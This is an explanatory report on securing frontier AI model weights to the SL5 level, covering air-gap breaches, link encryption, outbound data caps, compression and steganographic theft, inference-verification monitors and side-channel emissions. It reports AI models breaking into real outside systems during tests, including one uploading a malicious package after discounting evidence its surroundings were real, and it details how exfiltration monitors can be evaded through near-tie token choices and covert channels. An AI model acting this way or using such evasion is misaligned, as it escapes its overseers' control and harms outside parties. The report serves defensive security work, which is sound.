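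No lab will ever reach SL5 if every defence poses "no significant hurdle" to a leading state. That is a very strong claim, because a lab that cuts its network connection and guards its building forces the attacker to recruit an insider or tamper with equipment, which takes longer and risks exposure. The claim is also difficult to disprove, since a successful defence against a secret operation seldom becomes public. SL5 requires a system to stop only most top-priority operations, so a single successful theft would not prove the level unattainable.

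Many of the experts independently named sound basic infrastructure and confidential computing as priorities. Confidential computing is hardware isolation meant to keep data secret from a machine's operator during processing. The experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones improve security most, so they can't tell a lab that can afford only half the measures which half to choose.

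### What nobody can check from outside

Labs keep their defences private because a detailed description would help an attacker. Anthropic removes parts of its public roadmap for this reason and shows the full version to full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also provides for outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, who may see more than the public does.

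Outsiders have to judge a lab's security from policy documents, leaks and publicised break-ins. A rating of SL3 on that basis could be too low, because a lab may have strong protections it never mentions, or too high, because a lab can't disclose an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Secrecy also worsens the competitive problem, because a company that had improved its security would find it hard to prove this to its rivals, who might then suspect it of cutting corners and cut corners too.

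Inspectors with full access to a lab could confirm that it had installed the walls, locks and data limits, but they still would not know whether these could stop a leading state unless they attacked them with comparable tools. Nevo notes that commercial testers cannot replicate the advanced techniques of state operations, so a lab that hired the best testers could still overestimate its security.

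## How have isolated networks been breached, and what would isolation require here?

Armies and intelligence agencies disconnect, or "air-gap", some networks from the outside world so that attackers can't hack them remotely. But an air-gapped network is never fully cut off if people use it for work. Its software needs updates, its users need new data, broken parts need replacing, and staff come and go every day. An AI lab would have more of this traffic than most, because it buys data in bulk, changes its code daily and keeps replacing failed chips in very large clusters.

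Even good checks leave some risk when so many items enter an isolated network. Suppose a lab brings in 1,000 disks, software packages and spare parts a year, and each has one chance in 10,000 of carrying something malicious past the inspectors. The chance that at least one malicious item gets through is about 10% in a year and 39% over five years. Halving the number of items would reduce the risk about as much as halving the chance that inspectors miss a malicious one, and a lab can more easily confirm that it has cut the number.

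### How attackers crossed the gap

In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz got into classified US military networks. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the worm on a flash drive, which someone plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. NSA analysts found the worm in October 2008, when copies inside the network tried to contact their controllers. Antivirus researchers had seen it elsewhere in June, so it may have been inside for months. The Pentagon has not said publicly what data, if any, was taken. It banned flash drives for a time and, according to press accounts, spent about 14 months clearing the worm from its networks.

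Stuxnet, a worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. Later versions first infected five Iranian companies, apparently contractors, and probably reached the plant on USB drives or engineers' laptops. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had carried in an earlier version. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid its changes from the engineers' software. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. An early version was in circulation by November 2007, but nobody identified the worm until June 2010.

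A weight thief would have more in common with GoldenJackal, a spying group that the Slovak security firm ESET has described. The group attacked isolated machines at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021, and attacked a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. It first infected internet-connected computers, then waited for people to carry USB drives between them and the isolated machines. The drives carried malware in and stolen files out. ESET published its account in October 2024, about five years after the first embassy intrusion.

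These cases fit a wider pattern. ESET's *Jumping the air gap* (2021) examined all 17 malware toolkits then publicly known to target isolated networks, covering 15 years. All of them used USB drives to cross the gap and attacked Windows machines. None used the covert radio or acoustic channels that academics have demonstrated. Attackers still use removable drives. In February 2026, the security firm Zscaler described new tools from APT37, a North Korean group, that use them to pass commands and stolen data between connected and isolated machines. Zscaler's account is mainly about how the tools work, with little on how long such an intrusion lasts or how much it yields.

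A lab without USB drives is not necessarily safe. Researchers usually find these toolkits on the internet-connected side, where antivirus products can report back to their makers. An intruder who used a bribed technician or a tampered server would leave researchers much less to find. The 17 toolkits are therefore good evidence of what works against ordinary government offices but weak evidence of what a top-priority operation would try first.

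Model weights are also much larger than an embassy's documents. RAND proposes that a disk leaving the isolated network hold at most a hundredth of the weights, which would force a thief to take out at least 100 disks. At one a week, that would take almost two years, about as long as GoldenJackal's intrusion in the European Union lasted. The size of the weights doesn't protect against sabotage, though. Once Stuxnet was inside, it could do its damage without sending anything out.

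### Connections that nobody intended

Isolation also fails by accident. RAND's study includes one expert's estimate that classified networks have about 300 unintended communications with the outside a year. Most are presumably brief and harmless, but they happen at organisations with strict rules, trained staff and decades of practice, so a lab building its first isolated network should expect mistakes too.

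AI companies have already made mistakes in isolating their models. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. OpenAI had a comparable accident in July, when its models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

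None of these incidents involved the theft of weights, and test environments presumably have much lighter controls than SL5 would require. But they show why a stray connection is more dangerous with AI agents inside the network. A forgotten cable between two ordinary servers might carry no traffic for years, but an agent trying to complete a task may explore whatever it can reach, so it is likely to find the cable and may use it. Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so a lab can't count on a model to stop when it reaches the real internet.

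The problem matters for the SL5 draft, which allows AI models to run experiments in confined machines on the outer network. If the confinement failed, the model would still be on a network with no outside connection, unless someone had created one by accident.

### Closing the crossing points

Besides banning external links and wireless devices, Thiergart and colleagues require staff to physically remove or disable the wireless hardware inside all Red Zone equipment. This is safer than turning wireless off in software, which an update or a careless administrator can reverse.

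Data still has to come in through the staging areas. The lab must record which version of its screening software checked each item, so that it can scan old deliveries again when the software improves. Intruders in the known cases often went undetected for years, so a lab will sometimes learn about an attack long after the malicious file arrived. With this record, it would know which deliveries to search.

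The NIST catalogue suggests hardware that lets information flow in only one direction. A common design is an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Placed between the staging area and the internal network, it would let data in but prevent malware from sending anything back. This would have blocked the route GoldenJackal used to get stolen files out, but it would not have stopped Stuxnet, which only had to get in to do damage. A lab that worries about sabotage as well as theft would still depend on screening incoming data.

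The catalogue also tells organisations to run exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out of the network. Thiergart and colleagues leave the frequency to the lab. If unintended connections really occur almost daily on classified networks, a yearly test would miss most of them. Automatic probes that constantly try to reach an outside address, and raise an alarm if they succeed, would work better.

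Large transfers between Weight Enclaves regularly travel on encrypted disks, and attackers have breached isolated networks most often through portable storage of this kind. Encryption protects the contents if someone steals a disk in transit, but it does not stop malware that writes itself to the disk before encryption, because the receiving enclave will decrypt the malware along with everything else. The lab could reduce this danger by having a simple, separate machine check that each disk contains only numbers in the expected format. It would also need to keep the disks under guard and use them for nothing else.

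The disks would also slow training across several sites. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step. If a step takes ten seconds, they do so 8,640 times a day, far more often than couriers could carry disks between sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, a form of reinforcement learning in which sites exchange updates once a day, but they acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.

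### Can a lab trust the links between its sites?

The outer SL5 Network can extend to other cities, although Thiergart and colleagues describe it as air-gapped. Between nearby buildings, a lab can run its cables through a hardened or alarmed conduit. It can't guard hundreds of kilometres of fibre this way, and it will probably rent the fibre from a telecoms company. On long links, the lab therefore has to rely on encryption instead of physical separation.

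A box at the edge of each site, called an inline network encryptor, encrypts everything that leaves and decrypts everything that arrives from its partner at the other end. The draft requires two of these boxes in a row, from different suppliers, so a spy who taps the cable has to defeat both. This requirement follows an NSA practice known as the "Rule of Two".

Crypto AG shows why the supplier matters. The *Washington Post* reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned this Swiss maker of encryption machines for decades. They rigged its products and read the messages of many of the more than 120 governments that bought them. Also encrypting the messages with an honest supplier's machine would have kept them secret. A second machine would have helped less if the same agency had controlled both suppliers, and a buyer would have had little chance of discovering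 that.

The draft requires each encryptor to pass the US government's FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3 or above. The validation includes how the device protects its keys and resists tampering. Government bodies and their contractors can buy encryptors that meet the NSA's higher Type 1 standard. Thiergart and colleagues say these may be preferable if the government cooperates, and they leave open whether the commercial grade is good enough.

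Extra encryptors also make outages more likely. The draft's open questions mention encryptors that "fail closed", meaning that a fault cuts the link rather than letting data through unencrypted. With two at each end, all four have to work. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link is down for about 35 hours a year, compared with about 18 with one at each end. A lab could install a spare chain, but it would then have twice as many devices to protect.

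The draft leaves open whether all this is enough against a leading state. One can reasonably argue that it is, because governments send secrets over encrypted links every day, and attackers in the known breaches of isolated networks bypassed the encryption rather than breaking it. The opposing argument is that a state may secretly know of ways to break the encryption, as the NSA and IBM once secretly knew of differential cryptanalysis. An encryptor is also a computer, and an attacker on the cable can send it any data, so a zero-day in its software could let the attacker in.

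The harm from a breached link depends partly on what the link carries. Under the draft's rules the weights stay in their enclaves or travel on disks, so an eavesdropper would get research discussions, code and model outputs. The lab would suffer a serious loss of ideas but would not lose the weight file. An attacker who could also send data through both encryptors would be a worse threat, because they would be inside the outer network and could start attacking the enclave's boundary. A lab that takes top-priority operations seriously should therefore have as few sites as it can, and should treat a convenient city office as a real security risk.

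### The December 2026 cryptography findings

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It gave a partly new reason, which was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

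Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the findings were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The statement does not name the affected algorithms or explain how much easier they have become to break. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

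In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that the NSA's guidance rejects many elliptic curves, a widely used basis for encryption, but still accepts others. It also accepts RSA, an older method, with keys of at least 3,072 bits. Bellovin infers that an AI system has found an attack that threatens the rejected curves, and that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem behind RSA. This is plausible, but the guidance is weak evidence for it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance does not describe the rejected methods as broken or weakened, and that none of them were approved for these government networks anyway.

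The findings matter to a lab's links because encryptors commonly use public-key cryptography, the family that includes RSA and elliptic curves, to agree on a secret key. A faster cipher such as AES then uses that key to encrypt the traffic. Anyone who can break the key agreement can read the traffic, even if AES is sound. The second box would add more protection if the lab required a different method of key agreement in each. With only a few sites, the lab could also have couriers deliver the keys and avoid public-key methods on the links.

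The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. SMBlog notes that the agency has secrets to keep for 75 years or more. Model weights lose most of their value much sooner, as newer models overtake them, so a lab has more to fear from a mathematical attack within a year or two than from a quantum computer in 2045. AI has just made such an attack more likely. A state that stole one of the unreleased models might also use it to find the same weaknesses.

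Signatures may be the harder problem. The draft's AI chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and check the signature with keys built into the hardware. If an attacker could forge that signature, a malicious update that staff carried across the air gap could pass the check. The NSA warns that such built-in checks may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that some equipment may need replacing.

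Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. They had expected the move to take several years. An executive order from June gives US agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement and until 2031 to move them to post-quantum signatures, according to Matishak and Martin. A lab that aims to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 needs to switch before those deadlines.

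The new methods could have weaknesses of their own. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. At the end of November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. Martin's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reported that one paper gives new ways for a quantum computer to attack those standards, while the other three support their security. The attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. NIST (2026) has assessed the results and remains confident in its standards.

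A lab that switches to the new standards should therefore be ready to switch again. The NSA asks operators to buy equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. A lab choosing chips and encryptors now for a building that opens in 2028 should put that requirement in the purchase contract.

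## Can a limit on outgoing data make theft too slow?

Even a lab with sound encryption has to expect that an intruder will one day get in unnoticed. The outbound data cap limits the damage. Most of what researchers need from a Weight Enclave is tiny compared with the weights, so the hardware at the boundary can restrict outgoing data to a very low rate. An intruder who controls every computer inside would still need years to extract a full copy.

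Thiergart and colleagues treat the cap as a backstop in case monitoring misses the theft. They let each lab set the cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs. Otherwise, the draft requires other controls.

### How long a theft would take

RAND gives the example of a server that accepts researchers' code and data through one interface and returns results through another, at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leave. (RAND equates the rate with about 100 bits per second, but it is actually about 111 bytes, or nearly 900 bits.)

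The protection weakens quickly if each user has a separate allowance. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. An intruder who took over all 50 could steal a one-terabyte model in 20 months. RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month across all routes allows the same rate of theft. Under either rule, 60% of the model could leave each year, whereas RAND's own example of a safe total is less than 1% a year. A lab should set the total first and then divide it among its staff.

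A thief can also shrink the file before sending it. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, but models still work decently with 4 bits per weight, which would cut the 20 months to five. RAND advises labs to assume 4-bit weights and then add a large safety margin, for example by treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is. One reason for the margin is that some models consist of many specialised parts, and a quarter of the weights might be dangerous on their own.

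Later research supports a large margin. Compression normally has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it after the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They split each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest entry in a shared list, so they had to store little more than the entry numbers. They then rebuilt the model and trained it further.

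The researchers compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights 16-fold, to about one bit per weight. After retraining on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 56.5% before. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5% to 48.5%, at roughly 11-fold compression, but the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much text as the smaller model. A state with plenty of chips could retrain for longer.

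Brown and colleagues also say that 100-fold compression is possible with minimal loss, but the evidence is much weaker. They found that a 70-billion-weight model compressed 160-fold still had weights numerically close to the originals, but they did not run the compressed model to see whether it worked. A multiple-choice test also doesn't show whether a compressed frontier model could still do AI research, which is probably what a state would want it for.

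The table shows how long a one-terabyte model would take to leave under two of RAND's limits.

| Compression | Evidence that the copy would work | At 50 gigabytes a month | At 1% of the weights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exact copy | 20 months | 100 years |
| 4-fold | Common practice | 5 months | 25 years |
| 16-fold | One small model, after retraining | 38 days | 6 years |
| 160-fold | Similar weights only | 4 days | 8 months |

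The monthly limit gives little protection if 16-fold compression works on frontier models. The 1% limit would still delay a thief by six years, and newer models would probably have made the stolen one obsolete by then. RAND warns that capping output may stop working altogether if much smaller models become dangerous.

### What the lab itself needs to send out

The stricter limit could badly disrupt research. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 AI agents on its protected model, each writing 50 tokens a second at two bytes per token. Together they send out a megabyte a second, or a terabyte in under 12 days. They would use up the 50-gigabyte monthly allowance in 14 hours and the 1% yearly allowance in less than three hours.

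The draft standard suggests several ways to send less data. The enclave can remove the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, combine many results into one summary, or extract only the facts someone needs. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move into the enclave, so their traffic never crosses the boundary. The protected model can also write only a high-level plan for an experiment, for less capable models on the outer network to carry out.

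If reasoning made up 90% of the agents' output, removing it would still leave about five times the monthly allowance. Sending only plans saves far more. A 2,000-token plan is four kilobytes, so even the 1% limit would let almost 7,000 plans out each day. But the weaker models may carry out the plans badly, and staff who want to know why an agent made a choice would have to read its reasoning inside the enclave. Each system moved inside also adds software where the lab wants as little as possible.

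The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about rate limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to that work. RAND does not say what kinds of use each side had in mind, but the arithmetic suggests that which side is right depends on the use. A cap suits a lab that mainly wants research results from its model, but would be much harder to work under at a lab that serves the public or runs thousands of agents that produce a lot of text.

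### Training at more than one site

The cap also makes it hard to train one model in several places. For a one-terabyte model, each update that the sites have to share is about as large as the model itself, so sending one would take 20 months under a cap of 50 gigabytes a month. Even if the lab could shrink each update a hundredfold, it could send only five a month, while ordinary training needs thousands a day.

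Encrypted disks could handle the volume, since a courier can easily carry a terabyte a day, equivalent to a steady connection of about 93 megabits a second. The delay is the difficulty, because under the daily exchange Thiergart and colleagues suggest, each site would train alone for a day while its copy of the model drifted from the others. It is not clear how well the lab could combine the copies afterwards.

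Regular disk shipments also create a way around the cap. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. Shipping model-sized disks every day would turn that rare decision into a daily one, and people tend to check familiar requests less carefully. A corrupt employee with access to the encryption keys could also read the disks.

Until someone finds a better way to train across sites, a lab that wants SL5 should plan to fit its largest training run into one facility. That may limit the size of the run to what one site can power and cool.

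### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A public service sends out so much data that a simple cap does little to slow theft. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) consider a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. At two bytes a token, the cluster sends out a terabyte of legitimate answers in about 21 minutes. Streaming answers to customers word by word adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, which cuts the time to about 12 seconds. A lab could add the packaging on a separate machine outside the protected area, but the answers themselves would still have to leave that area.

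An intruder could hide stolen data in those answers, a technique called steganography. A compromised server might choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1 wherever both words would fit. An accomplice posing as a customer could then recover the data from text that looks normal.

Brown and colleagues model such a theft with a simple formula, in which the number of days needed is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s).

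M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the output each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The paper assumes a model of 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 fake accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, and a hidden share of 10%. Under these assumptions, the theft takes about 16 years without compression and about six months with 32-fold compression. If the lab has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. One generated image per account per day would shorten the theft of the compressed model to less than four days.

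These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The researchers assume the chance of detection stays constant however fast the thief works, and 32-fold compression goes beyond the level at which their small model kept nearly all of its score. They also tested ways to make stolen weights less useful. Training a model to resist compression made the job only 3–10% harder. A hidden watermark, which records where and when a copy was in use, survived light retraining, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. The watermark would help a company that found its model on sale, but it would not help if a foreign state were running the model in a secret data centre.

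### Checking that the answers are genuine

A lab can make hidden messages much harder to send by checking that its answers came from the model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose such a check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). A language model usually picks each token partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the random choices, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get almost the same answer.

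In this design, the server that passes answers to customers records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted machine then takes a random sample and works out which tokens the model should have chosen. It can process a finished answer in one pass, which takes several times less computing time than generating it. The tokens don't always match exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently, which can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. The machine therefore estimates how likely each token is, given the seed and normal rounding errors, and flags those that are too unlikely.

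A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only where more than one token would pass the check. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that the check leaves less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity usable, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days. The 0.5% is an upper bound on the leak from tokens that pass the check, and they expect real attackers to leak less.

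The bound rests on the strong assumptions that no one has tampered with the checking machine or the records, that the attacker cannot predict which answers the lab will check, and that there are no side channels. The checker also needs its own copy of the model, which gives a state another target. Rinberg and colleagues present the method mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5.

A 200-fold slowdown also gives less protection at a very large service. Cankaya and colleagues put the remaining leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, an attacker who controlled every answer from their 200,000-chip cluster at full load could extract a terabyte in under three days, or a copy compressed 16-fold in about three and a half hours.

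A lab might catch such a leak by combining weak evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps a running score, which rises when mismatches are too large or frequent to be rounding errors. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a level that honest traffic should have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching. In tests on four open models, it caught every simulated leak by an attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. When set to raise an alarm at a single "dangerous" token, the 2025 rule missed these leaks and raised false alarms in nearly every run of 250 honest answers. This counts against one simple way of using the rule, since Rinberg and colleagues left each lab to decide when to raise an alarm.

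An attacker who knows the seed can confine hidden data to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the new monitor caught none of these leaks within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token. It caught all of them on another model at a slightly lower rate, because that model's honest answers contained fewer large mismatches. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also have to learn what normal traffic looks like from a server they know to be clean, so a state that had tampered with the server before delivery could make its leak part of the normal pattern.

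The more direct remedy is to remove the rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues point out that inference can already be exactly repeatable if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. They cite the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which in April 2026 released software for repeatable inference on a large model, supposedly with little loss of speed. The checker could then reject any answer that differed by even one token.

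Checking answers helps most when the lab also caps outgoing data. If 50 gigabytes of model text left an enclave each month and a thief could use only 0.1 bits of each token, stealing even a copy of the weights compressed 16-fold would take about 17 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in fewer than 3,000 tokens.

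## Can leaking signals betray the weights or their keys?

The outbound data cap limits only what leaves a Weight Enclave through its network connection. Computers also give off radio waves, sound and heat, and their power use fluctuates. A spy who can measure any of these may learn what a machine is processing without using the network.

The signals depend on the data because a chip represents each bit as a voltage, and changing a bit moves a little electric charge. A calculation that changes thirty bits draws slightly more current than one that changes three. These variations in current make wires and circuit boards act as weak radio transmitters, and some of them travel back along the power cable.

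Compromising emanations are signals that reveal data by accident, and the US name for the field is TEMPEST. In a covert channel, malicious software inside the machine produces a signal on purpose, for example by making the processor run a heavy load to send a 1 and idle to send a 0. A lab that kept out all malicious software would have no covert channels, but its machines would still produce compromising emanations. Covert signals are easier to receive than accidental ones because the software can use a strong signal and repeat it.

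### From cipher machines to laptops

Engineers at Bell Labs discovered leaking signals by accident in 1943, when an oscilloscope jumped in response to an encryption machine, built for the US military, elsewhere in the laboratory. According to the NSA's declassified history *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, they then recorded signals from a military code room about 80 feet away, across a New York street, and recovered about 75% of the text.

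Governments kept their standards secret, and GIAC's *An Introduction to TEMPEST* describes the document that sets out the US requirements as classified. The Dutch engineer Wim van Eck made the subject public in 1985 by showing how to read a computer screen from a distance. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) credits him with the first published paper on such leaks to use equipment anyone could buy.

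Sound can also reveal keys. In 2013 Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered 4,096-bit RSA keys from laptops within an hour by recording the faint, high-pitched noise of their electronics. A phone beside the laptop could pick up the sound, and a more sensitive microphone worked from 4 metres away. But the laptop had to decrypt messages the researchers had chosen, and a lab's machines have little reason to decrypt messages from strangers.

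### What emissions reveal about AI models

To find a weight, an attacker records the signal while the chip multiplies that weight by known inputs. For each value the weight might have, the attacker predicts how many bits each calculation would change and compares the predictions with the recordings. One recording is far too noisy to reveal the weight, but over thousands or millions of recordings, the predictions for the correct value match best.

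In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method on two small Nvidia computers of the kind that runs AI inside cameras and drones. They removed the heatsinks and placed a probe on the circuit board, among the capacitors near the chip. On a Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network, which took ten days of measurement and up to 20 million recordings. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters.

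The computation then took about six minutes per weight. A one-terabyte model with 16-bit weights has 500 billion weights, so one machine would need almost six million years. The work is easy to split up, so a million machines could finish in about six years. But the attacker would first need good recordings from every chip that holds part of the model, and would have to know the model's architecture and the inputs to each calculation.

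The method has since improved. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Tensor Cores, the parts of an Nvidia chip that do most of the multiplication in modern AI models. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on an Orin Nano. A weight typically took a few hundred thousand recordings or fewer, whereas the earlier attack needed up to 3 million on the same type of computer. By combining signals from three calculations, they recovered one weight with about 10,000 recordings.

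The same team placed an antenna a metre from an RTX 4090, a large consumer graphics card, with glass in between. The card was running a language model with about a billion weights. The researchers assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to pick the eighth from 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one weight they tested, fifth for another and twelfth for a third.

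This experiment comes closest to the conditions in a data centre. The RTX 4090 has 128 processing blocks, compared with eight in the Orin Nano and 132 in Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. But the researchers measured only one card, and they ran the same calculations on it repeatedly. They describe exploiting the leak at this distance as "not yet practical". No public experiment appears to have recovered weights from a data-centre chip through its emissions.

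An attacker can learn a model's architecture more easily than its weights. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, identified the types and sizes of a network's layers with 99.91% accuracy on Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip for devices. They removed the fan and heatsink, held a probe over the most revealing spot, and ran their own models on the device for comparison. Maia (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, used a $3 magnetic sensor on the power cable to work out the architecture of networks running on graphics cards. A rival state might want the architecture itself, and a power cable is easier to reach than the surface of a chip.

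Emissions can also reveal a model's answers, which the draft SL5 standard aims to protect. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer, while it ran a small language model. When the model wrote one of the 50 words they had trained their system on, the system identified it 97.2% of the time. For new words, the system's top 100 guesses, from a vocabulary of about 128,000, included the right one 67% of the time. The researchers had fixed the processor's speed and limited each answer to two tokens, so a server handling many requests at once would be much harder to read.

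### Why keys are in more danger than weights

Malicious software can create a signal deliberately instead of relying on a weak accidental one. *PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) varied the load on a computer's processor to send data along its power line. A sensor on the computer's own power cable received 1,000 bits a second, and one at the building's electrical panel received 10. Mordechai Guri, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has demonstrated many other channels. *RAMBO* (2024) uses a computer's memory as a radio transmitter, and *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020) uses its power supply as a loudspeaker.

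Leaking a one-terabyte model at 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only a quarter of a second. *xLED* (2017) compares the speeds of several other channels, which range from thousands of bits a second to a few bits an hour. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes another channel, between two GPUs in the same server. A program on one GPU signals to a program on the other by slowing that program's access to memory in a pattern.

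| Channel | Speed | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from USB wiring | 4,800 bits a second | 0.05 seconds | 53 years |
| Power line, at the computer's own cable | 1,000 bits a second | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
| Memory delays between two GPUs | 20–50 bits a second | 5–13 seconds | 5,000–13,000 years |
| Power line, at the building's panel | 10 bits a second | 26 seconds | 25,000 years |
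| Fan noise | 0.25 bits a second | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
| Heat passing between neighbouring computers | 1–8 bits an hour | 1–11 days | Over 100 million years |

The times for a terabyte assume a single transmitter. If 1,000 infected machines could each send 1,000 bits a second without interfering with one another, they would need only three months, or about six days for a copy compressed 16-fold. The attacker would need receivers close to most of those machines, and no public experiment has shown anything on this scale. But a large hall contains far more potential transmitters than a bench experiment, so a lab shouldn't rely on the transfer taking 250 years.

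Accidental emissions also put keys at more risk than weights. Attacks on the AES cipher typically recover a key one byte at a time, and a 256-bit key has only 32 bytes. An attacker can spend weeks on each byte and still finish within a year or two if the lab keeps using the same key.

A state that steals an encryption key also needs the data it unlocks, which it might get separately by stealing an encrypted disk in transit or recording the traffic between sites. A stolen signing key could be worse, because the thief could use it to approve malicious code. The lab can limit the damage by using a new key for each disk, so that a stolen key unlocks only one disk and an eavesdropper has little time to capture each key. It can also split an important key between two devices in different rooms. The draft suggests splitting secrets this way for operations that need two people's approval.

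### Shields, filters and separate wires

The basic precaution is to keep cables that carry unencrypted secrets away from every cable that leaves the area, since a current in one wire induces a smaller current in nearby wires. Optical fibre helps because it carries light, which doesn't induce such currents.

Power lines need filters that let through the 50 or 60 hertz mains supply and block higher frequencies. Ordinary computer equipment does not provide enough protection. Guri and colleagues' power-line channel used frequencies below 24 kilohertz, while the US interference rules they cite start at 150 or 450 kilohertz. A computer could therefore meet these rules and still leak a key through its power line.

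Builders line a room or cabinet with metal to stop radio waves. Thiergart and colleagues require this for the whole Red Zone and call for shielded racks around the Weight Enclave machines that process protected models. One reason is that an advanced AI model might itself learn to vary a machine's emissions to send messages. The shielded racks would also keep signals from reaching a bug hidden elsewhere in the room.

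The racks should weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels (dB). Every 10 dB cuts a signal's power to a tenth, so 100 dB cuts it to one ten-billionth. In open space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a listener one metre away would have to move 100 kilometres away for the same reduction. The frequency range includes the RTX 4090's signal at about 2.6 gigahertz, and metal shielding that met the specification should easily stop the leak that Horvath and colleagues measured through glass.

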